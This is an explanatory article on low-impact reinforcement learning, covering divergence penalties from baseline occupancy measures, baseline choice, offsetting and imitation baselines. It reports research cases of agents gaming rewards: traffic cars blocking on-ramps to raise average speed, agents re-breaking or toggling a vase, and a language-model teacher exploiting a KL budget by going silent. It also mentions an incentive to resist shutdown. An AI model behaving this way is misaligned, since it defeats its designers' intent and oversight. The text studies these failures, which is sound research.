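# Low-impact reinforcement learning with penalties on divergence from a baseline occupancy measure

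## Reinforcement learning, side effects and occupancy measures

Low-impact reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent to carry out a task while disturbing little else around it. The agent is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment and learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward usually covers little beyond the task, so the agent loses no reward for damage that the designers didn't think to include. Low-impact methods subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from a baseline, such as doing nothing or following a policy that people already trust. One way to measure this departure is to compare how the agent and the baseline divide their time among the possible states of the environment. This division of time is called the occupancy measure, and much of the theory becomes easy when expressed in occupancy measures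 instead of policies.

### States, policies and return

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state.

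A working example needs only four states. A robot starts at Home and has to reach another room. The safe route goes through a Corridor and reaches Goal on the second step. A shortcut takes one step but knocks over a vase, so the robot ends in Goal-with-broken-vase (Broken for short). Goal and Broken are absorbing, meaning the robot can't leave once it enters. Both give a reward of 1 per step, while Home and Corridor give none. The robot can also do nothing, which leaves it where it is.

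We consider three policies. *Wait* is the no-op policy, which always takes the action "do nothing" and never leaves Home. *Careful* goes from Home to Corridor to Goal. *Fast* goes from Home straight to Broken.

Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, and the return of a policy adds up the discounted rewards, averaged over the runs that the policy produces:

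$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar r_0 + \gamma\,\bar r_1 + \gamma^2\,\bar r_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here r̄_t is the average reward at step t over the runs of π. The factor 1 − γ is a convention. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes it, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out, which only rescales the return. With the factor, the weights on the time steps add to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step.

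In the example, γ is 0.9 and the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. *Wait* earns 0. *Careful* misses the reward on the first two steps and collects it on every later one, so it earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.81. *Fast* misses only the first step and earns 0.9. An agent that maximises return therefore chooses *Fast* and breaks the vase, gaining 0.09 over *Careful*.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure μ of a policy applies the same weights to visits instead of rewards:

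$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}w_t\,p_t(s,a),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$$

Here p_t(s, a) is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t.

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the weights as a geometric distribution over time, which μ averages over. If someone stops the robot with a 10% chance at every step, including the first, then μ(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state s taking action a when it is stopped.

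Rewards in the example don't depend on the action, so we only need the state occupancies, which are μ(s, a) summed over actions. *Wait* stays at Home. *Careful* is at Home for the first step (weight 0.1), in the Corridor for the second (0.09) and at Goal for the rest (0.81). *Fast* is at Home for the first step and in Broken from then on.

| Policy | Home | Corridor | Goal | Broken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
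| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Fast | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Not every list of four numbers that sums to 1 is an occupancy measure. The robot cannot spend time at Goal, for instance, without having come through the Corridor. The flow constraints express this bookkeeping, one equation for each state s:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,q(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')$$

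Here q(s) is the probability that a run starts in s. Some papers write μ0 for this starting distribution, but below, μ0 always means the occupancy measure of the baseline. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side is the time that starts there plus the discounted time that flows in from all states, including s itself. For *careful* at Goal the equation holds, since 0.81 = 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.81).

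Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations, and any non-negative μ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Summing the equations over all states gives total = (1 − γ) + γ × total, so the total is 1. The attainable measures therefore form a bounded region defined by linear equations and inequalities. Such a region is a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same polytope by its corners, as the convex hull of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. In the example, *wait*, *careful* and *fast* are three of the corners and span a triangle. A fourth deterministic policy walks into the Corridor and stops there, with occupancy (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). It earns nothing and can be ignored.

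Convexity here means that the average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. If the robot flips a coin before the run starts and follows *wait* on heads and *fast* on tails, its occupancy measure is the average of the two, (0.55, 0, 0, 0.45). If it instead flips the coin at every step, it leaves Home by the shortcut with probability one half per step, so it usually leaves soon and its occupancy is about (0.18, 0, 0, 0.82). Averaging action probabilities does not average occupancies, so optimisation over policies is in general not a convex problem, even though the same problem over occupancy measures is. Belomestny and colleagues call this "hidden convexity".

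The return is now a dot product. Swapping the sum over time with the sum over states and actions turns the definition of return into

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

With the reward vector (0, 0, 1, 1) over the four states, this gives the last column of the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a linear programme, because it maximises a linear function over a polytope. Such a function reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, in this case *fast*.

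Going back from a measure to a policy takes one division:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}$$

In states that the policy never visits the denominator is zero and any choice of action will do.

The example needs a reference policy, meaning one that acts and that people trust, as a second baseline alongside *wait*. Suppose the robot's existing controller follows *wait* in 50% of runs, *careful* in 49% and, by mistake, *fast* in 1%. Mixing the rows of the table in those proportions gives an occupancy of (0.55, 0.0441, 0.3969, 0.009) and a return of 0.4059. The example includes a small share of *fast* because some divergences become infinite when the agent visits a state that the baseline never visits.

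The division formula turns this mixture into a single policy. Home has a total occupancy of 0.55, of which 0.5 comes from doing nothing, 0.049 from stepping into the Corridor and 0.001 from taking the shortcut. Dividing each by 0.55 gives the equivalent policy's probabilities at each step at Home, which are about 0.909 for doing nothing, 0.089 for the Corridor and 0.0018 for the shortcut.

Two policies with equal occupancy measures have equal returns for every reward function, but they can still differ in how likely an accident is ever to happen. The original mixture, for example, breaks the vase in 1% of runs, while the single policy, which always leaves Home eventually, breaks it in 2%. Both spend the same discounted time in Broken, 0.009, because the breakages under the single policy tend to come later.

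### Side effects and the penalised objective

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such thing. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives the rest no weight, so an agent can cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task, such as the 0.09 that *fast* gains over *careful*.

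More training would not remove the side effect, because *fast* is already the optimal policy for the given reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reserve the term "side effects" for effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied that optimal policy. They split the reward a designer would want into a part about the task, which is comparatively easy to write down, and a part about how to treat the environment in general. A penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for the second part, and it assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

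Some tasks require large changes, though. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid cooking. A penalty can be small enough that the reward for the omelette justifies breaking the eggs, yet large enough to outweigh the small benefit of walking into the vase. The agent's behaviour then depends on the balance between reward and penalty.

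With occupancy measures the general objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\,D(\mu,\mu_0)$$

where μ ranges over the polytope and μ0 is the occupancy measure of the baseline. D is a divergence: a number that is zero when the two distributions are equal and otherwise tells how far apart they are, not necessarily symmetrically. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. At λ = 0 the solution is *fast*. As λ grows the solution moves towards the baseline, which may well mean that the robot gets less done. For *careful* to beat *fast*, the penalty has to charge *fast* at least 0.09 more. The reference policy gives it something to work with, since *careful* spends about twice as much time at Goal as the reference does, while *fast* spends a hundred times as much in Broken.

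When D is convex in μ, optimising the penalised objective is a convex reinforcement learning problem, which means choosing a policy to minimise a convex function of its occupancy measure. Every local minimum over the polytope is global, so an optimiser that can move freely there will not get stuck at a suboptimal point. But Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some convex objectives no fixed reward has the same solutions. A fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a convex objective may have its only optimum away from the polytope's corners, at a stochastic policy.

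Krakovna and colleagues use a simpler penalty than a divergence between occupancy measures. At each step, they subtract a weighted deviation measure, which scores how far the current state is from a baseline state. If the baseline state is fixed, this penalty acts as another reward function, and its discounted total is linear in the occupancy measure μ. With a divergence between occupancy measures, the penalty for one more visit to a state depends on how much time the agent already spends there.

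### Two lines of work

The objective draws on two lines of work. Work on impact measures effectively began in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues proposed an "impact regularizer" and identified a problem with its simplest form. An agent penalized for every difference from the initial state will resist all change, including change caused by other people. They suggested comparing the agent with a hypothetical passive policy instead, or with a policy known to be safe but suboptimal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Armstrong and Levinstein, uses as its baseline a world where nobody ever switched the agent on.

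Krakovna and colleagues then separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add a third problem, the agent's model of the world. They argue that only predictable effects should count, because any action eventually changes the weather. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still characterises the side-effects literature by its penalties on deviation from a baseline state or trajectory.

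Research on convex objectives over occupancy measures developed without side effects in mind. Penalties on the divergence between an occupancy measure and a reference one go back at least to REPS, an algorithm that Peters and colleagues published in 2010, as *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) notes. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), Hazan and colleagues wanted an agent that spreads its visits as evenly as possible over the states. Their method repeatedly takes the slope of the objective at the current state distribution, uses it as an ordinary reward, and adds the resulting policy to a growing mixture. Zahavy and colleagues showed that exploration, imitation of an expert and learning under constraints are all instances of one convex problem. More recently, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*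 (2026) treats environments that are initially unknown but have a linear structure.

Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two lines of work, although they worry more about reward hacking than side effects. They distinguish the proxy reward, on which the agent trains, from the true reward, which its designers would want if they could write it down. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so the highway runs freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a penalty on divergence from the occupancy measure of ordinary driving discourages it without anyone having to think of on-ramps beforehand. Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the baseline policy visits. *Robust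 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) adopts that definition but trains the agent against the worst reward function that is still correlated with the proxy to a given degree. Solving for that worst case gives an objective of much the same form, the proxy return minus a penalty that grows with the divergence from the baseline's occupancy measure.

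## Choosing the baseline and justifying it

The penalty λD(μ, μ0) can only be as sensible as μ0, the baseline's occupancy measure. A designer can take μ0 from the agent's starting state, from what happens when the agent does nothing, or from a policy that people trust. In the robot example, the starting state and doing nothing give the same μ0, (1, 0, 0, 0), because nothing in the house changes unless the robot changes it. When other people are around, the two baselines differ because people change things even if the robot does nothing.

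Total variation, a simple distance, is enough for comparing baselines. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two occupancy measures, which equals the share of discounted time that would have to move between states to turn one measure into the other. Both *careful* and *fast* are at a distance of 0.9 from *wait*.

### The starting state and interference

The simplest baseline is the starting state, held fixed. μ0 then puts all its mass on that state, so the agent is also penalized for changes other people make, the problem that Amodei and colleagues identified. Suppose that, if the robot does nothing, a person in the house eats a sandwich after the first three steps. The sandwich is then there for 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271 of the discounted time and gone for 0.729, whereas in the baseline it is always there. If the state records only the sandwich, a robot that does nothing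 is penalized for a distance of 0.729, while a robot that stops the person from eating the sandwich gets no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and built a small test for it. A dish of sushi rides on a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as fast with or without pushing the dish off the belt. On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 the wanted one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding penalties for lost options lowered the score to 0 when they were measured against the starting state, but raised it close to 1 when they were measured against inaction. Another penalty with the starting-state baseline did no harm, but only because it was the same whatever the agent did. It penalized the agent for being unable to return to the start, which is always impossible in this environment.

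### Inaction from the start

If μ0 is instead the occupancy measure of the no-op policy, the person eats the sandwich under the baseline too, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting it happen. It incurs a penalty for any difference its actions make, for as long as that difference lasts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, formally define interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero. A penalty on divergence from the baseline policy's occupancy measure, μ0, creates no such incentive, because without a task reward the objective is −λD(μ, μ0), which is zero at μ0 and negative everywhere else. The frozen starting state fails this test because its μ0 is not what doing nothing produces. In a changing environment, that μ0 may not be the occupancy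 measure of any policy.

Experiments in the same paper support the role of the baseline. An agent that earned extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable took the sushi off the belt once per episode. When the reward counted only tasks that would also have been achievable after inaction, the agent never took the sushi off. When a neural network estimated the reward, the same change lowered the rate from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The number of side effects in the other test environments did not change.

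Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method avoids interference, but their proof covers only deterministic environments. They illustrate the difficulty with stochastic ones using an example in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10% of runs. The agent should not stop the person in those runs or break the vase in the others. An occupancy measure averages over both. If the state records only whether the vase is whole, an agent can match μ0 exactly by always stopping the person and then breaking the vase itself in an equal share of the other runs. Recording in the state whether the person came in removes this particular loophole but makes the state larger. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing runs with the same random seed, which works in a simulator, but they don't see how to do it elsewhere.

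Penalties computed step by step also require the agent to know how much time has passed, because they compare the state at step t with the state that inaction would have produced by then. The penalty therefore no longer depends on the current state alone. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) suggests computing one penalty at the start instead, by comparing a simulated run of the agent's policy with a simulated run of inaction. In the comments, Krakovna proposes picking a random whole number N, running both policies for N steps, and comparing the two final states. If N follows the geometric distribution behind the occupancy measure, those states are samples from μ and μ0. A divergence between occupancy measures is therefore the same kind of penalty, except that it compares whole distributions instead of pairs of states.

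### Offsetting

Measuring against inaction can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward. Under the no-op policy the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

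Penalties based on occupancy measures lead to the same behaviour. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays on the belt for three steps and is broken from then on. The robot can take the vase off after one step and either leave it off or put it back one step later, in which case it rides for two more steps and breaks.

| Plan | On the belt | Off the belt | Broken | Distance from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
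| Do nothing | 0.271 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Take it off and stop | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Take it off, put it back | 0.2539 | 0.09 | 0.6561 | 0.09 |

Both rescues earn the same single reward, so for any positive λ the robot prefers to put the vase back.

In the experiment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while agents penalized for taking the vase off the belt, relative to an inaction baseline, mostly scored 0. Agents penalized only for irreversible losses did well. They could have put the vase back at any time, so rescuing it incurred no penalty and left them nothing to offset.

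One response is that the fault lies in the reward, which is given for the act of rescuing the vase, although the designer wants the vase to stay whole. Krakovna and colleagues propose a reward for every step at which the task is complete, here 1 for each step with an intact vase. Doing nothing then earns 0.271, taking the vase off the belt for good earns 1, and putting it back earns 0.3439. After subtracting λ times the distance, taking the vase off for good is best when λ is below 0.81, and doing nothing is best when λ is above 0.81. No λ makes putting the vase back the best plan. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna recalled that in the first version of this environment the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each time. She now also sees the offsetting as a fault of the reward function.

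Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewards can do this. A reward large enough to keep the agent in the completed state may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of staying there. Many tasks have no completed state and give reward incrementally. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, the host of the interview, added that a reward function for curing cancer would have to be very long, because the point of a cure is that people live longer and do things with the time, and nobody can list all of that. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and said that she had no good answer.

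### Stepwise inaction

Another response is to use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for just the last step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the robot is penalized only once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent avoided both putting the vase back and taking the sushi under every penalty that used this baseline.

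Stepwise inaction does not correspond to any fixed μ0. The baseline states that the agent meets over a run have the distribution

$$\mu_{\text{step}}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,q(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\mu(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',\text{no-op})$$

This is the flow equation with the agent's last action replaced by the no-op. The agent's μ appears on the right-hand side, so the baseline changes with the agent's policy. In the robot example, the baseline is (0.19, 0.081, 0.729, 0) when the robot follows *careful* and (0.19, 0, 0, 0.81) when it follows *fast*. After the robot breaks the vase, the baseline it is compared with also has a broken vase most of the time.

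If the penalty compares state occupancies, no fixed μ0 can reproduce the penalties given by stepwise inaction. For example, an environment might have two rooms, with each run starting in either one with probability one half. One policy stays in its starting room, and another changes rooms at every step. Averaged over runs, both spend half their time in each room, so any D(μ, μ0) over states penalizes them equally. Stepwise inaction never penalizes the first policy but penalizes the second at every step.

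Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, points out that a stepwise inaction penalty depends only on the previous and current states, which is quite common for a reward function. With a fixed deviation measure, it is therefore an ordinary reward and needs no convex optimisation. But its effect depends heavily on the deviation measure. If every change of state is penalised equally, *fast* is penalised once, with weight 0.09, and *careful* twice, with total weight 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.171, so the robot would be penalised more for going round the vase.

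### Delayed effects and the front door

The moving baseline also misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the fall is already part of the baseline by the time the vase hits the ground, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. One rollout starts from the current state, where the vase is in the air, and another from the baseline state, where the agent still holds it. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two rollouts at every later step, with discounting, because a comparison at one chosen step misses whatever happens after it.

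Rollouts do not solve the whole problem. An example about a front door persuaded Krakovna to change her mind about stepwise inaction. An agent has to open the door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. After that, inaction leads to an open door and a broken vase, so closing the door does not cancel that penalty. Inaction from the start compares the house with one where the door never opened and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

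Vika gives a more alarming version, in which an agent accelerates along a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian. It will keep its speed if it does nothing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and from then on the collision is the default, so braking would count as a deviation and probably add to the penalty.

Closing the door, stopping at the light and putting the vase back on the belt are all offsetting, since each undoes an effect of the agent's own earlier actions. Keeping the vase safe was part of the task because people wanted it, while the open door was only a means to the task. Comparing states or occupancy measures can't show which effects people wanted, so a baseline of inaction from the start encourages all offsetting and a stepwise inaction baseline encourages none. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

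As a compromise, Vika proposes running inaction from the start but restarting it from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The baseline then includes the rescue of the vase but not the opening of the front door on the way to the shop. This requires rewards that arrive rarely and only for real progress, and in the AXRP interview she called the idea "a bit hacky". Naiff and Goel consider another compromise, in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited window of time and compares it with inaction from the start of that window. This agent would close the door on its way out, but would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago. They worry more about late reversals because other people may have made decisions that rely on the change. The agent is still not penalized for effects that appear after the window closes.

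### A reference policy

Neither version of inaction works as a baseline for a car on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over the wheel from a human while the car is moving. Under the no-op policy the car soon crashes, so nearly all of μ0 falls on crashed states, and an agent that drives safely is almost as far from the baseline as it can be. Under stepwise inaction, as Krakovna and colleagues note, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because letting go of the wheel at any point on a winding road would lead to a crash that spilled the coffee anyway.

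The natural baseline for driving is an ordinary driver. Here μ0 is the occupancy measure of a reference policy, and the agent incurs a penalty only for spending its time differently from that policy. In the robot example, *careful* lies at a distance of 0.459 from the existing controller and *fast* at 0.891, whereas both lie at 0.9 from *wait*. Using the existing controller as the baseline therefore distinguishes a careful trip from one that breaks the vase, which a no-op baseline cannot do under this distance.

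The separation is not enough to protect the vase. The controller is idle in half of its runs, and total variation gives the same penalty for replacing those runs with careful trips as for replacing them with shortcuts. For any λ between 0.1 and 1, the best mixture takes the shortcut in 51% of runs, which are the 1% in which the controller already takes it plus the 50% in which it was idle. Avoiding this requires a divergence that penalizes multiplying the probability of a rare event more than increasing the probability of a common one.

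A reference policy also changes what the penalty means. It penalizes the agent for helpful departures from the controller's habits, such as working when the controller would be idle, but not for matching the controller's 1% of accidents. Someone also has to supply the policy. Lindner and colleagues note that writing one from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. In the discussion under Vika's post, Alex Turner, who developed another of the main impact penalties, suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction at each step. The agent would then try to improve on that policy without straying far from it.

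### Chaotic environments

In some environments, every action eventually changes almost everything. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* gives the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should count as low impact, because many minor events could have tipped the result. Like Naiff and Goel, they propose counting only predictable effects. If Alice's chance of winning is one half with or without the breakfast, the breakfast has no predictable effect on the result.

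Occupancy measures already include this remedy because they average over chance. An action that changes which storm arrives, but not how often storms arrive, leaves μ unchanged. The same averaging hid the agent's breakages behind those of the person who walks into the room. A designer can compare single runs that share a random seed to catch the agent's breakages, but this brings back the problem of chaos.

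Lindner and colleagues doubt that the remedy will keep working. An agent with a very good model of physics can foresee which storm its actions will cause, so the two distributions are far apart. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would be a poor solution, because it needs predictions to avoid side effects. When ordinary actions such as moving have large predicted effects, a high λ stops the agent from acting at all. A λ low enough to let it move may also let it cause a hurricane, unless the penalty distinguishes a hurricane from a change in the weather. Sensitivity to unusual actions matters less, because few tasks require them. For example, a penalty that stops a robot from firing weapons would rarely interfere with its work.

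### Consistency over time

Armstrong also found that some impact penalties lead an agent to restrict its own future actions just to avoid later penalties. For example, an agent that is penalized whenever its ability to reach some other goal changes may accept a single penalty to make it impossible for itself to go south, even though it never intended to go there. It can then walk wherever it likes without further penalty, because the other goal is now equally far out of reach from everywhere.

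Armstrong first took this inconsistency as a flaw of stepwise inaction, where the baseline resets at every turn, but later traced it to penalties that involve the best the agent could do with its available actions, as in measures of attainable utility. If the penalty compares states without any such optimisation, it is a reward function for all three baselines (the starting state, inaction from the start and stepwise inaction), and an agent that maximises a reward function has no reason to restrict its own future actions. He adds a caveat that weakens this result. One can describe "the agent can no longer go south" as a new state instead of a smaller set of actions, which makes the agent formally consistent without changing its behaviour.

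A divergence between occupancy measures is not a fixed reward function, so Armstrong's reassurance does not apply to it. In the two-room example, suppose μ0 is split evenly between the rooms and changing rooms slightly reduces the reward. Before the run starts, the best plan is to stay in whichever room the run begins in, since this matches μ0 exactly across runs. But if the agent replans after finding itself in the first room, staying would put all of its time there, at a distance of 0.5 from μ0, and if λ is large enough it starts moving back and forth between the rooms. The agent avoids this by planning once, over all possible starts, and then following the resulting adjusted reward, which is the task reward minus λ times the gradient of the divergence at the chosen occupancy measure. This adjusted reward stays fixed for the rest of the run.

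### Why stay near the baseline?

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say that it represents what happens by default, good or bad, and that its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause. The two justifications support different choices of μ0.

The argument from safety has three steps. An agent that is switched off does no harm, the no-op action amounts to being switched off, and a policy that stays close to harmless behaviour does little harm. The moving car is a counterexample to the first step. The second is shaky outside toy environments, where, as Krakovna said on AXRP, "doing nothing" has no clear definition. A robot standing in a corridor is in people's way even if it never moves. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* tries to avoid the problem by routing the switch-on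 signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and comparing the world where the signal arrives with the world where it doesn't. But the engineers would probably notice that the machine was off and try again, so even this default needs patching. (It also makes one standard divergence infinite.)

The third step holds up better. If the true reward of every state lies between 0 and 1, the agent's true return can fall short of the baseline's by at most the total variation distance between their occupancy measures, even if nobody knows the true reward. The weak point is the assumed range, because if one state is a thousand times as bad as the others are good, spending about a thousandth of the time there cancels the reward from all the others.

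The argument from causation does not need the default to be safe, because it defines impact as the difference between the world with the agent and the world without it. Vika argues that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* applies the same idea to value instead of states. It gives the environment separate dynamics for the case where nobody deploys an agent, and calls performance detrimental if the designer's true return falls below what those dynamics yield. A broken vase is detrimental in this sense but not catastrophic, so the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far the return has fallen from the no-deployment value towards this second value.

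Measuring harm in terms of value avoids counting helpful changes as harm, but it requires the true reward, which the designer could not write down. A divergence penalty does not need the true reward, but it penalizes good and bad changes alike. Under both approaches, the default is ambiguous. If the company had not deployed the driving agent, a human would have been at the wheel, so "no agent" and "the agent does nothing" are very different baselines. A default that excuses the agent from events it did not cause also excuses it from helping, so a rescue robot that watches someone drown counts as having had no impact.

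If people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, most arbitrary changes will make things worse, which is another reason to penalise change. Lindner and colleagues credit this assumption to Shah and colleagues (2019). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* extends the argument from the starting state to everything that would happen without the agent. It gives three reasons: people have already improved the world, they will go on improving it, and their preferences evolved to fit it. For example, people want oxygen because they evolved where there was oxygen. The second reason favours inaction over the starting state as the baseline, because keeping the world in its starting state would exclude the improvements that people are about to make.

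One objection is that changing the default is harmful only on average. Lindner and colleagues point out that impact can be neutral or positive, and a penalty proportional to the size of the change ignores the difference. The premise that people have arranged the world to suit themselves is also weakest where they most want help, as with a burning building or a tumour, because there they want the default changed.

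The usual justification for a reference policy is that designers write and check a reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, so it probably works in the states that ordinary behaviour visits. Nobody has checked it in other states, and an agent that searches for high reward will tend to find the ones where it is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward only under the baseline policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, cite an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a simple proxy reward and a more complex "real" one were very similar on the states that the base policy produced. As training on the proxy moved the agent away from that policy, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

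This argument seems stronger than the ones for inaction, because it gives a reason to stay close to a policy that acts. But it only supports staying close to the behaviour the designers had in mind. Staying close also limits what the agent can achieve, because a policy much better than the reference may spend its time in states that the reference never reaches, and the penalty treats those states the same as bad ones.

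Finally, a designer can let the agent hand any decision to a human. An agent that always does so has the occupancy measure of the human's own policy. This baseline is always available, and it is acceptable if people accept what that human would have done. The agent should then depart from it only where it has good reason to expect an improvement. The designer no longer has to define "doing nothing", but someone who knows enough to answer well must be available, and a capable agent might influence the answers. The agent also needs a good model of what the human would do to know when it is departing from the baseline.

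### Learning the baseline by imitation

Designers usually obtain a baseline policy by training a model to imitate records of human behaviour, and the penalty then pulls the agent towards that model. The most common case is language models, which developers fine-tune by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a model that predicts human text. This divergence measures how much evidence the agent's actions provide, on average, that they came from the agent rather than the baseline.

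Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to an imitation of people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose that the robot's real controller never takes the shortcut, and that the reference policy chooses *fast* 1% of the time because of an imitator's mistake. The imitation is still good by the usual standard. An agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the controller, because the agent sometimes takes the shortcut and the controller never does.

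An imitator that reasons perfectly has the same weakness. The paper considers one that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such hypothesis, there is a second that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and then has people maximise the agent's reward. If the second hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2 to the power −Δ times the weight of the first. No data can lower this ratio before the event, because until then the two predict the same actions.

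Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximising reward, which adds only about Δ bits of divergence in total, however long it continues. Δ is small when the reward and the event are both simple to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

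They looked for the same pattern in a real model. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Its total divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, so the teacher could reliably earn half the maximum reward again and again. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

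With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher also responded with silence, but less consistently. That budget allows behaviour that the model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student's friendly remarks with silence, so the agent was probably much further from real people than from the model of them. Another language model, used to compare transcripts, rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

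The experiment supports the theorem's central step, that an agent can adopt a simple, inhuman habit while incurring only a small penalty for diverging from an imitator. It does not confirm the theorem directly, because Mixtral is not an ideal reasoner and the silence resulted from the particular reward used. The results concern sequences of actions, not occupancy measures, but an estimated μ0 has the same weakness. A cautious learner leaves some weight on states missing from its data, and an agent can seek those states out.

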